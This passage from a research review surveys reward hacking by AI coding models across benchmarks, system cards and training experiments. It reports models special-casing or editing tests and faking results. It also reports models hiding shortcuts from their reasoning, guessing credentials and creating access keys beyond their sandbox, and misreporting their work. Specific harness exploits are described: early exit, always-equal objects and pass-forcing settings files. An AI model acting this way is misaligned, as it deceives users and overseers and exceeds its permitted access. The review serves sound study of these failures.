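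Every model hacked more on the harder versions of Thaman's tasks, whereas easier tasks drew more cheating in ImpossibleBench. These results don't conflict, because difficulty changes different things in the two benchmarks. Thaman's harder versions take more work to solve honestly but no more work to hack. ImpossibleBench's tasks have no honest solution at any difficulty, and a harder project mainly makes cheating more work.

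### Other tasks, other rankings

Which models hack most also depends on the kind of task. Claude models did well in Thaman's tests. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and there Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest hacking rate of seven models, at 76.1 per cent. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the lowest, at 20.8 per cent.

In the small study where o3 hacked most across four scenarios, o1-preview came second, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, although both Claude models are better programmers. One scenario was a chess game against an opponent too strong for any of the models. With plain instructions, o1-preview hacked 16 per cent of its games and the Claude models hacked none. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which readily special-cased tests, apparently had no general tendency to win by any available means. We would expect this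 pattern if training had rewarded hacks on coding tests in particular.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested on security tasks sometimes tried to cheat, and that more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. AISI attributes the differences between models largely to how developers trained them, including their alignment training, but it inferred this from the lack of a trend and did not compare training methods. On similar tasks, *Every Model Cheats* (2026) found cheating by both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Models can therefore cheat without RLVR for long reasoning, although a non-reasoning model may still have been trained with test-based rewards.

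Weaker models showed larger gaps on SpecBench, but the gap can reflect lack of skill as well as cheating. Zhao and colleagues found one clear case of hard-coding there, a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table of stored answers.

### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Thaman found hack rates of 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two models share their architecture and pretraining, so the difference has to come from later training. Comparing models from different companies can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because those models differ in too many other ways.

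Each rate is based on about 275 observations, so V3 hacked about twice and R1-Zero about 38 times. V3's true rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.6 per cent, and R1-Zero's from 10.0 to 18.5 per cent. The bottom of R1-Zero's range is still almost four times the top of V3's. Thaman also reports that R1-Zero hacked more than V3 in all four kinds of work. V3's rates for each kind, from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, are hard to interpret because each is based on only about 70 observations, so a single hack would give a rate of about 1.4 per cent.

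The two models also hack differently. V3's hacks mainly involved reading answers from files left in its workspace, while R1-Zero's mostly involved faking the results of steps it had skipped or tampering with the programs that measured its work.

Differences in capability can't easily explain the gap in hack rates. R1-Zero completed 81.2 per cent of the tasks and V3 completed 77.8 per cent, but their hack rates differed 23-fold. This is the closest published comparison to one between equally capable models with different amounts of RLVR, and the result matches the training-signal explanation's prediction.

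But R1-Zero also missed the training that made V3 a usable assistant, in which DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on prepared examples and trained it towards answers that people prefer. If that training teaches a model to do what the user wants, R1-Zero might hack more because it never had that training, and the test-based rewards might have added little. Thaman therefore describes the comparison as observational and attributes the difference to the later training as a whole.

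V3's training also included some outcome-based rewards for passing tests, although Thaman describes it as focused on supervised fine-tuning. The comparison is therefore between a small amount of test-based training and a great deal of it, which probably makes the contrast smaller than it would be if V3 had never had such rewards.

A better comparison would add a third model with both R1-Zero's heavy reinforcement learning and V3's assistant training. DeepSeek-R1 comes close, since DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and preference training. Thaman did not test R1, but another study did.

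### Four pairs of open models

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner compared V3 with R1 and ran three similar comparisons. They used eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its user would not want. Two settings use LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong test, like the one-off impossible tasks. In a data-entry setting, a file that should describe a task is empty, and the model can invent an answer that satisfies a loose check. The non-coding settings include a sales job in which the model can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale, and a customer-service job in which it can send its rating link mainly to friendly customers.

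In all four pairs, the model with more reinforcement learning hacked more often:

| Before | After | Increase in hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 56% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral 1.2 | 56% to 170% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | QwQ-32B | 56% to 170% |
| OLMo-3-32B-Think-SFT | OLMo-3-32B-Think | 32% |

These are relative increases, so a rise of 56 per cent would take a hack rate of 20 per cent to about 31 per cent. That is far smaller than the 23-fold difference between V3 and R1-Zero. The tasks are different, and V3 may have had more room to rise on Thaman's. But R1-Zero also lacked the assistant training that R1 had, which may explain part of its very high rate.

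On average, hack rates rose by 301 per cent in the three coding settings and by 43 per cent in the other five. All of the later models were trained with RLVR on mathematics and code, so the training-signal explanation predicts a larger rise on coding tasks. It accounts less clearly for the rise in sales and customer service. Training on tests may have taught the models to pursue a good score more generally, or longer reasoning may have made them more likely to notice opportunities to hack.

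The contrast between 301 and 43 per cent may also exaggerate the difference, because a relative increase depends heavily on the starting rate. Rises from 5 to 20 per cent and from 35 to 50 per cent are both 15 percentage points, but the first is a relative increase of 300 per cent and the second is 43 per cent.

Some of the earlier models were also too weak to hack. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that these models struggled with the more complicated tasks, particularly data entry, and faking one part of a task requires being able to complete the task. Data entry is one of only three coding settings, so this could account for a substantial part of the 301 per cent rise. To that extent, the rise fits the capability explanation, with reinforcement learning as the source of the capability. This explanation is less likely in the multiple-choice settings, where a model hacks just by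 choosing the answer it knows will score well.

The OLMo pair is useful because both models write out long reasoning. The developer fine-tuned the earlier model on reasoning examples from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then produced the later one with preference training and reinforcement learning. The hack rate still rose, so a change from short answers to long reasoning can't be the whole cause. The rise was the smallest of the four, perhaps because the earlier model had already learned some hacking by imitation. Even this pair doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR, because the later model also had preference training.

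All four pairs, which come from four developers, show an increase after reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning had no effect and each pair were equally likely to go either way, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of four increases, so the consistency is encouraging but not decisive. Without the developers' training records, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't determine how much of the rise came from hacks that training had rewarded and how much from the style of reasoning that training produces.

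### More reasoning without more training

Letting a model reason longer usually makes it better at difficult tasks without changing its parameters. If capability leads to hacking, the hack rate should rise with the amount of reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at low and high reasoning settings. For Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the low setting allowed about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning and the high setting about 16,000.

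All six models hacked more at the high setting, but the error ranges overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one task on which more reasoning led to less hacking. For the two Claude models, the hack rate with reasoning off was at least as high as at any other setting. This is hard to explain if models hack mainly by reasoning their way to an exploit. Some hacks may happen almost without deliberation, and a little reasoning may be enough to stop them.

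The small overall rise fits the capability explanation, but it does not rule out training as the cause. A model that learned during reinforcement learning to reason about its score could also hack more when it has more time to reason.

### o3 during its training

OpenAI can compare its models with earlier versions of themselves, which outsiders usually can't do with commercial models. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied checkpoints of o3 saved during a period of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training.

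Over that stretch, the model reasoned more about how its work would be rewarded or graded and who might be checking it. In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which it said it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. It also searched its environment more often for a grading program that it assumed was there. METR similarly saw o3 look for answer files that did not exist, and these checkpoints suggest that the searching increased during reinforcement learning.

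The checkpoints do not show that reinforcement learning made o3 hack tests more. In many of the alignment tests, misaligned actions became more common or stayed about as common, but successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments throughout this part of training. That low rate fits poorly with the simple training-signal explanation, in which a model learns to take its grader into account because hacks keep earning rewards. The model may also have learned this from honest successes, since knowing what the grader checks helps with legitimate work too.

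A companion post, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, describes a simpler test. The prompt contains a direct instruction and a hint that an odd number would earn a reward, and the model has to choose which to follow. A late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early one, across several wordings. This happened when the prompt described the quantity as a reward, score or grade, but not when it used "cost" or "loss", so the late checkpoint wasn't following every hint it saw.

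An early checkpoint can produce an odd number as easily as a late one, so the late checkpoint is probably more inclined to do it. Its capability also let it follow the hint even when the researchers had written it in a notoriously unreadable programming language, which the checkpoint decoded by reasoning alone.

The released o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint. It had been through safety training, which is unlikely to have made it less able to follow the hint. It may have become less inclined to pursue rewards, or it may have recognised the prompt as a test. Either way, the tendency to hack remained, since the released o3 had the second-highest hack rate in Thaman's table.

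## Hack rates in later and more capable models

Anthropic has published hack rates for many of its models since May 2025, and most of the rates fell while the models became better programmers. If greater capability were enough to cause test hacking, the models that followed o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet should hack more than those two did. But Anthropic trained its models against hacking throughout this period and also changed its tests, so the lower rates don't establish what originally caused the hacking.

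### The fall after Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's longest-running measurements use two sets of coding tasks. For the hack-prone tasks, Anthropic picked hard problems from its training tasks on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to hard-code answers or special-case tests. Each problem also had a reasonable honest solution, according to the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A classifier checked the solutions for hacks, and hidden tests checked whether the code worked on cases the model hadn't seen.

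The impossible tasks look like ordinary requests to Claude Code, but each contains an obstacle that Anthropic doesn't reveal, such as a faulty test or missing software.

In its August 2025 addendum, Anthropic reported classifier-measured hack rates of 44 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 4 per cent for Sonnet 4, 9 per cent for Opus 4 and 12 per cent for Opus 4.1 on the hack-prone tasks. The newer models also hacked less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the impossible tasks, especially when instructed not to hack.

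The addendum also corrected the rates at which the models hacked impossible tasks when told not to. Anthropic had first reported 5 per cent for Opus 4 and 10 per cent for Sonnet 4, but the correct figures were 19 and 7 per cent. The company had suggested that Opus 4 might be easier to steer than Sonnet 4. On the corrected figures, Sonnet 4 appears easier to steer.

One impossible task asks for a function that calculates the area under a curve, but Anthropic gave the last of its four tests a wrong expected value, about 0.15 instead of 0.84. In one attempt, with no instruction against hard-coding, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct function, failed that test, and then special-cased all four. In another, with the instruction, it still special-cased the faulty test. Opus 4 also added a special case without the instruction, but it told the user that the expected value looked wrong. With the instruction,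 it kept its correct function and reported the faulty test. Both attempts without the instruction count equally as hacks in a simple hack rate, although only Opus 4 warned the user.

Results on the hack-prone tasks probably exaggerate the improvement, because Anthropic chose those tasks based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacks. If two models each hacked 10 per cent of all training tasks, but not the same ones, a set chosen from one model's hacks would give that model a very high rate and the other a low one. Anthropic doesn't say it chose the impossible tasks this way, and without an instruction, the hack rate fell less on them than on the hack-prone tasks.

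### What Anthropic changed in training

Anthropic made several changes at once when it trained the Claude 4 models. It closed loopholes in its training environments, made the reward harder to earn by hacking, and rewrote task instructions that didn't match the rewarded behaviour. It also improved the classifiers used to detect hacking during training, and trained human reviewers to recognise hacks in coding tasks.

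Anthropic reported that hard-coding fell by an average of 67 per cent in Opus 4 and 69 per cent in Sonnet 4, compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A plain average of the six corrected rates for each model, including those from the two training environments, gives reductions of about 61 and 69 per cent.

Since the Claude 4 models, Anthropic has also used inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents reward hacking as acceptable in that environment. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes using the method in a significant share of coding environments, including those most open to hacking. The method is meant to stop a model that hacks in training from learning to misbehave more generally, not to prevent the hacks themselves.

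In its September 2025 *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic attributed most of the reduction in hacking across its recent models to sturdier environments and rewards, along with monitoring that quickly revealed problems. This reduction does not show that the training signal caused the hacking, because sound tests reduce hacking whatever its origin. If half the attempts at a task pass honestly and a hack fails, the group-relative formula gives the hack an advantage of −1, which makes it less common. A model that had picked up hard-coding from human code in pretraining would therefore also hack less after such training.

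To separate these effects, Anthropic would have to train versions of one model with only some of the changes, and it has published no such comparison.

Anthropic wrote that hacking was particularly pronounced in Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new). Thaman's later tests showed the same rise, followed by a fall to zero for Sonnet 4.5. Programming ability rose at each step, so it can't explain both the rise and the fall by itself. A change in training could explain both, but Anthropic hasn't published what it changed between the first two models.

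### Revised tests and near-zero rates

In September 2025 Anthropic revised the hack-prone set. It added problems on which Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had hacked, and fixed bugs in the hidden tests that had made hack rates look slightly too high. This table shows the rates for both versions:

| Model | Classifier, first version | Hidden tests, first version | Classifier, revised | Hidden tests, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
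| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44% | 23% | 64% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 12% | 14% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9% | 13% | 16% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12% | 14% | 14% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 1% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | 6% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | 0% | 0% |

In the first version, the classifier rate fell by at least 70 per cent between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the newer models, but the hidden-test rate fell by only 40 to 50 per cent. The newer models might therefore still have been writing code that fitted only the visible tests in ways the classifier missed. The revised figures make this less likely, because the hidden-test rate falls from 41 per cent to between 5 and 7 per cent. The bugs probably account for part of the difference between versions, although the mix of problems also changed.

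Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 hacked almost none of the revised tasks. Selection may again have lowered their rates, since Anthropic had chosen the problems from older models' hacks. The models may also have been able to solve the tasks without a shortcut, as practically all of Opus 4.5's solutions also passed the hidden tests. Under the capability explanation, hacking should fade on tasks a model learns to solve, so near-zero rates on this set are not evidence against it.

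The behaviour can return when tasks are harder. METR reported in May 2026 that AI agents broke their constraints when tasks were hard. This is compatible with both explanations, but it shows why a low hack rate on a fixed set of problems may not last as users give models more difficult work.

### The plateau on impossible tasks

Impossible tasks control for capability better, because a model can't pass them honestly however well it programs. In September 2025, Anthropic kept the same problems but ran them outside Claude Code, parts of which had made models less likely to hack. It also reworded the instruction not to hack.

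Figures for three later models come from secondary sources. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), gives rates for that model and Opus 4.6, and the technology site All Things How gives them for Opus 4.7. Anthropic may have changed the test again before testing these models.

| Model | In Claude Code | In Claude Code, told not to hack | Later version | Later version, told not to hack |
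|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 7% | 70% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 19% | 85% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52% | 18% | 80% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | 30% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | 55% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | – | 37.5% | 20% |
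| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 45% | 12.5% |

Some secondary pages also give 45 per cent for Opus 4.5, but the rate in its own system card is 55 per cent.

Opus 4.1's rate rose from 52 to 80 per cent between the two versions, although the model was the same. Anthropic therefore advised readers to compare models with one another rather than rely on the absolute rates. It stated that the comparisons hadn't changed, but some had. Opus 4 hacked 27 percentage points less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code, while both models hacked 85 per cent of the time outside it. Opus 4's apparent improvement depended on the surrounding software, except when the model was told not to hack, which still cut its rate to 30 per cent.

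The samples may also be small. Anthropic doesn't state how many attempts it made with each model, but every rate in the two right-hand columns matches a multiple of 2.5 per cent, rounded to a whole number, as it would with 40 attempts per model. With 40 attempts, a measured rate of 45 per cent would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31 to 60 per cent. The drop from 80 per cent for Opus 4.1 to 53 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 would still be too large to attribute to chance. But Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview would differ by only seven hacked attempts, so it is unclear whether the rate has fallen at all since September 2025.

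Still, these results are good evidence that capability alone doesn't produce hacking. Sonnet 4.5 was a better programmer than Opus 4.1 and could have special-cased a test, but it did so less often. The results don't rule out a weaker version of the capability explanation, in which a model needs a minimum level of skill to hack and its training determines how often it does.

The plateau could mean that Anthropic removed the hacks it knew about but not a more general tendency to hack. The largest drops were on problems from the training tasks, where the company had been looking for hard-coding and special-casing. Sonnet 4.5 did much less of both. Its more common hacks were tests that checked a stand-in instead of the real code, and workarounds that left a bug unfixed. Anthropic also noticed that the model could be overconfident and not critical enough of its own code, but had no reliable way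 to measure how often this happened in use.

Alternatively, some models may literally interpret a request to make the tests pass. An explicit instruction made no difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on these tasks, but it cut Opus 4.7's hack rate from 45 to 12.5 per cent. A habit from training therefore seems a better explanation for the older model's hacking, and an ambiguous request a better one for much of Opus 4.7's. Opus 4.6 doesn't fit this pattern, though. The instruction barely affected it on coding tasks, and on impossible computer-use tasks it hacked more often with the instruction (31.6 per cent) than without it (24 per cent).

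### Fixes that models looked up

Models that stop special-casing tests can still avoid doing the work. In 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, audited results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks from real software projects. Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix in 63 per cent of its successes. It might have solved some of those tasks anyway, so its score without retrieval can't be calculated from the audit.

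This was far more common than in the Qwen Team's review of its own model, where retrieved solutions accounted for about 5 per cent of the passes. The tasks and the models' access to outside information differed, so the two figures don't show a trend over time.

Looking up a fix differs from special-casing because the copied code can be correct for every input, and a user with a broken program may be happy with it. But it undermines the benchmark, which is meant to measure whether a model can work out the fix itself, and it would distort training by rewarding searching when the developer meant to reward programming. Hidden tests can't distinguish a copied fix from one the model worked out, so Anthropic's near-zero rates on the hack-prone tasks don't conflict with Cursor's result.

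Anthropic now separately tracks how often models in training try to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that such cheating earned a reward in about 0.06 per cent of Mythos 5.1's attempts across a large group of coding environments. The rate for earlier models, from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, was between 0.12 and 0.44 per cent.

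These rates are low largely because the cheating rarely worked. In the environments used for both Mythos 5.1 and the most recent earlier models, the classifier flagged an attempt to cheat in roughly 20 to 28 per cent of episodes. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate, at about one episode in five. Anthropic cautions that whether such an attempt is wrong often depends on the context.

Training may do little to discourage these searches. A model that looks for an answer file, finds nothing and then solves the task properly still gets the full reward. The search takes only a little time, and it helps whenever a developer has left an answer behind. This could also explain why o3 kept looking for answers that didn't exist.

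More capable models aren't consistently more likely to use answers they find. When Anthropic's coding environment leaked an answer, Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user at about the same rate as earlier models, and much less often than Opus 5, a slightly older and generally weaker model.

### Loopholes that weaker models missed

When Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 to operate computers through a graphical interface, both the model's capability and the reward contributed to hacking. Some tasks opened at a login page but gave the model no login details. The reward favoured attempts that got past the page by guessing or, in extreme cases, by creating new access keys. An audit then found that around half of the company's computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or made it possible.

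Anthropic had searched these environments for loopholes before using them, but the older models it used for the search weren't capable enough to find some of the hacks. It also hadn't rechecked its older environments after improving the checks. Newer models can therefore exploit a test that older models couldn't.

It's less clear how much of Mythos 5.1's behaviour came from this reward. According to Anthropic, the guessing carried over to computer-use environments that didn't have the flaw. But in its follow-up test, every released Claude model it tried guessed login details in every attempt. Because the older models were already at 100 per cent, the test can't show that training on the faulty environments increased the behaviour in Mythos 5.1. Other flawed environments may have taught the older models to guess, or capable agents may simply guess when they have no other way past a login page.

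Checks on older environments can miss credential misuse. Anthropic's classifier never flagged Mythos 5.1 for misusing login credentials, or for searching for ones it shouldn't have, on a fixed set of environments from earlier models. It flagged 0.43 per cent of episodes across the model's full training mix, which included newer environments. Anthropic removed the affected computer-use environments from later runs until it could repair them, and added training tasks that discourage hacking.

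Some of the thinking behind such behaviour may now be present before reinforcement learning begins. When Mythos 5.1 began reinforcement learning, it already mentioned a grader in most of its longer coding episodes, even though the prompt hadn't. The rate hardly changed over the rest of that training. In o3, by contrast, reasoning about rewards and graders became more common during reinforcement learning.

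Mythos 5.1 could have picked up the habit of thinking about a grader from its earlier training data, which included text generated by other models and web pages from as late as June 2026. If so, reinforcement learning on one model may have shaped the next model's starting tendencies. But thinking about a grader isn't a hack, and Anthropic doesn't believe the model was gaming the grader in most of these cases.

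### Shortcuts that models don't mention

Measured hack rates can also fall because hacks have become harder to see. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google (October 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 per cent less often, but unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon itself had tried to game its grading during training in rare cases.

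Anthropic wrote in late 2025 that it had continued to avoid training on its models' reasoning, so its falling rates are less open to this problem. Its classifiers could still miss a new kind of hack, particularly if the company had used their results to decide what to train against. The hidden tests provide a check because they depend only on how the code behaves. On the revised hack-prone tasks, the hidden-test rate fell along with the classifier rate, from 41 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 1 per cent or less for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, so the decline in special-casing on those tasks is probably real.

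Newer Claude models also seem to misreport their work less often. Anthropic used a classifier to find training episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. In environments the models shared, the rate of these episodes fell from 0.59 per cent for Opus 4.6 to 0.18 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates could be higher.

The results for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are harder to interpret. According to Help Net Security, the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. This measures whether a model stays within the limits of its environment, not whether it special-cases tests. Mythos 5.2 also more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic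 says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

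## Training experiments that change the tests or the reward

A training experiment can hold the starting model fixed, which comparisons of finished commercial models can't do. Researchers train a model with a reward it can earn by hacking, then compare the result with the model before training, or with a copy trained on a reward it can't earn by hacking. Both versions start with the same knowledge and tendencies, so any large difference must come from the training.

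Comparing a model before and after training can't separate the effect of the reward from the model's growing skill at programming. Adding a second copy trained for as long on sounder tests mostly separates the two, but few published experiments include one.

### Rewards that a hack can earn

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model, weaker than the one that had discovered the exit-code trick, on small projects with some failing tests. The model earned a reward if every test passed at the end. It could edit the tests and the program that ran them, although its instructions prohibited this. After each attempt, the team undid any such edits and ran the tests again. They counted a solution as a cheat if it had passed before but now failed.

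The share of cheating solutions rose steadily over training as the model learned to change the tests, which was easier than writing the missing code. This count excludes hard-coded solutions, which pass with or without the test edits, but the researchers found by inspection that the model learned test editing most easily. The published curve covers only training with editable tests, so it doesn't show how the same model would have behaved with locked ones. Greater skill is unlikely to have caused the rise, however, because editing a test takes very little skill.

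*It's Just a Small Weapon* measured hacking on tasks separate from those used in training, which shows whether hacking learned in training carries over to other tasks. The team trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b for 50 steps, with 40 tasks per step and eight attempts at each task. Every training task could be hacked. In some, the model had to rewrite part of a library. The instructions forbade using the original, but it was still on the machine. In others, the model was given olympiad programming problems and could read the test cases and, for half of the problems, edit them.

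Before this training, gpt-oss-20b hacked 3 per cent of the impossible contest problems from ImpossibleBench. Afterwards it hacked 38 per cent (232 of 612 attempts over three training runs). Its instructions were to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, so following the request literally can't account for the rise.

On the impossible SWE-bench tasks, the hack rate rose only slightly, to about 19 per cent, but the training also made models worse at the original versions of those tasks, which have correct tests. On SWE-bench, at least, hacking increased while programming ability fell, which is the opposite of what the capability explanation predicts.

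### Ordinary coding practice as a comparison

The same study includes the second training run that most other studies lack, but the team ran it on two modified versions of gpt-oss-20b, not the original model. They had first trained both versions to follow a written set of rules, including a rule never to game an evaluation. One version learned that the rules apply because they are the model's own, and the other learned that they apply because they serve American interests.

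Copies of both versions then trained for 50 steps on either the hackable tasks or ordinary bug-fixing tasks from a public collection called SWE-smith. For the ordinary tasks, the training system restored the original tests before grading, so a model gained nothing by editing them. The table gives hack rates on the impossible contest problems:

| Model | Before coding practice | After ordinary practice | After hackable practice |
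|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3% | Not tested | 38% |
| Version whose rules belong to the model | 0.5% | 0.5% | 52% |
| Version whose rules serve American interests | Below 6.4% | 6.4% | 13% |

The first rule-trained version hacked about one attempt in 204 after ordinary practice and more than half of its attempts after hackable practice. On the impossible SWE-bench tasks, ordinary practice reduced hacking below its starting rate in both versions. Reinforcement learning on test results therefore need not make a model hack tests, and what the tests reward makes a large difference.

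The result for the second version is less clear. Its hack rate rose after ordinary practice too, and the gap between 6.4 and 13 per cent is small enough for variation between training runs to matter. The team ran the ordinary practice only once for each version. The training tasks also differed, since only the hackable set contained olympiad problems, which resemble the contest problems used to measure hacking.

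Ordinary practice raised the first version's hacking rate from 23 to 30 per cent on a different set of short tasks, whose prompts describe an exploitable scoring method, such as giving a thank-you note points for phrases like "grateful". Restoring the tests also doesn't stop a model from special-casing them, so the bug-fixing tasks may still have rewarded a few hacks.

Both versions had earlier been trained against gaming evaluations, but they still learned to hack. The team also mixed questions about the rules into the hackable practice tasks. These questions accounted for about a quarter of the text the model generated, but adding them did not reduce how often the models hacked the impossible tasks. A model can apparently learn to condemn gaming in conversation and still do it when a coding task rewards it.

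### What a model must know before it can hack

A reward can strengthen a hack only after the model has tried it, so some researchers give the model the idea. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* did this with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters from Alibaba, Google and Meta. The models trained for 500 steps on 1,461 difficult contest problems. The test harness had three known weaknesses that let a program end the tests early, return an object that counted as equal to anything, or add a settings file that made failures appear as passes.

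The team used a second, stricter checker only for measurement. An attempt counted as a hack if it contained one of the three tricks, passed the weak harness and failed the strict checker. This definition excludes unused tricks and tricks attached to correct programs.

In one set of runs, the prompt described the tricks, and all four models learned to hack. Their pass rates on the weak harness rose while their pass rates on the strict checker stayed near zero, so the training taught them almost nothing about solving the problems. The team tried five wordings of the prompt, from requests to hack to bans on hacking. The bans delayed and reduced hacking but didn't stop it. One Alibaba model could still identify the tricks as reward hacks when asked, yet it described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

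In another set of runs, the models first read synthetic documents about how the test environment works, and the later prompts didn't mention hacking. This setup imitates a model that has read software documentation in pretraining. Hacking emerged in all four models again. The Google and Meta models mostly ended the tests early, while the larger of the two Alibaba models mostly used the settings file. The Alibaba models also hard-coded test cases, which wasn't one of the three tricks. Hard-coding accounts for most of their passes on the strict checker.

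The design comes from *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reinforcement learning can lead a model to hack by using what it already knows about its test environment. They also found that a model that learns to hack can become misaligned more broadly.

A side experiment gives some evidence on whether knowledge and reward are both necessary. The team let other models consult code written by the trained models and counted how often they copied the hacks. Up to 85 per cent of another model's submissions contained a hack when the trained model had both read the documents and practised on the weak harness. The rate was close to zero when the trained model had only read the documents or only practised.

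This measures copying, so it is only indirect evidence of how the trained models themselves behave. Still, a model that hacked often would have given the others plenty to copy. It seems 500 steps of training on a weak harness were not enough for these models to discover the three tricks on their own. EleutherAI and Khalifa et al. also had difficulty producing hacking from the reward alone.

The capability explanation partly refers to this kind of knowledge, which is different from programming skill. A model can't use even the simple early exit without knowing roughly how a harness determines that a test has passed. A large commercial model has probably seen exit codes described many times before its reinforcement learning begins. Hard-coding requires even less background knowledge, because a model only has to see the expected value and return it.

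### Tests that are weak by accident

Researchers made the tests in those experiments exploitable on purpose. Ordinary training tests are more often weak by accident, and they let some wrong programs pass. Random marking errors tend to average out over many attempts, but a gap in the tests lets the same wrong program pass every time, so training keeps rewarding the same mistake.

Zhang, who found that most of the recurring errors were already present before training, also tested whether models learn to collect that reward. Zhang trained one copy of each small model with rewards based on the original tests, about three per problem, and another with rewards based on about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Each run lasted 400 steps, and Zhang repeated each version five times.

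The Qwen model trained on the weak tests earned 8.4 percentage points more reward during training than the copy trained on the stronger tests. On unseen problems, it scored only 0.2 points lower than that copy, and the data make a gap of more than 0.75 points unlikely. Its share of false positives also stayed flat, so the weak tests seem to have inflated its apparent progress without teaching it to exploit them.

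Some of those false positives came from faults in the generated tests rather than in the programs. Zhang audited all 2,821 from the Qwen runs and judged 48 per cent to be wrong programs. Most of the others were due to bad tests, invalid inputs, time limits or mismatched conventions. In the other two models, 45 and 63 per cent were wrong.

The wrong programs also didn't look like a trick the model was developing. The most common persistent error appeared in 55 rewarded programs, and no two of those programs were the same. A search for signs of deliberate hacking found none. These results fit selection better than learning, and even the selection was weak, because training doesn't reward an incorrect program more than a correct one that also passes.

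In 12 to 14 per cent of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program was a false positive, so false positives received all of the reinforcement. This was the one way growth could have sped up. Zhang extended the training of two of the models to 800 steps to see whether such groups became more common, and they didn't. The result is fairly strong for the DeepSeek model, where the experiment could probably have detected a rise of about 3.4 percentage points over the full run. It is weaker for the Llama model, where the experiment would more often than not have missed a rise of about four points.

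The result is hard to extend to models such as o3. Zhang's small models were writing short functions, not working in a project with files to search and tests to edit. They had probably learned less about test harnesses and had fewer ways to use what they had learned. The main runs also had only about 4 per cent as many steps as R1-Zero's training, which left little time for a rare hack to appear.

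A larger experiment also found no clear effect from adding tests. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026; a different Zhang) trained Qwen3.5-9B on 512 bug-fixing tasks, with and without 493 extra tests that caught about a quarter of the known false positives. They ran each version three times, with 80 steps and 10,240 attempts per run.

The added tests lowered the training reward on the tasks they covered by 13 percentage points. When the team applied the same tests to patches from the model trained without them, that model's reward fell by about as much. Both models were therefore writing wrong but passing patches at a similar rate, so neither set of tests had changed how often the model exploited gaps in the weaker tests. The two models' scores on new tasks didn't detectably differ.

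However, the agent in this experiment never saw the tests that decided its reward, which makes special-casing very difficult. Three-quarters of the false positives also remained in the strengthened version. The study measured whether patches were correct, not whether the model was trying to cheat.

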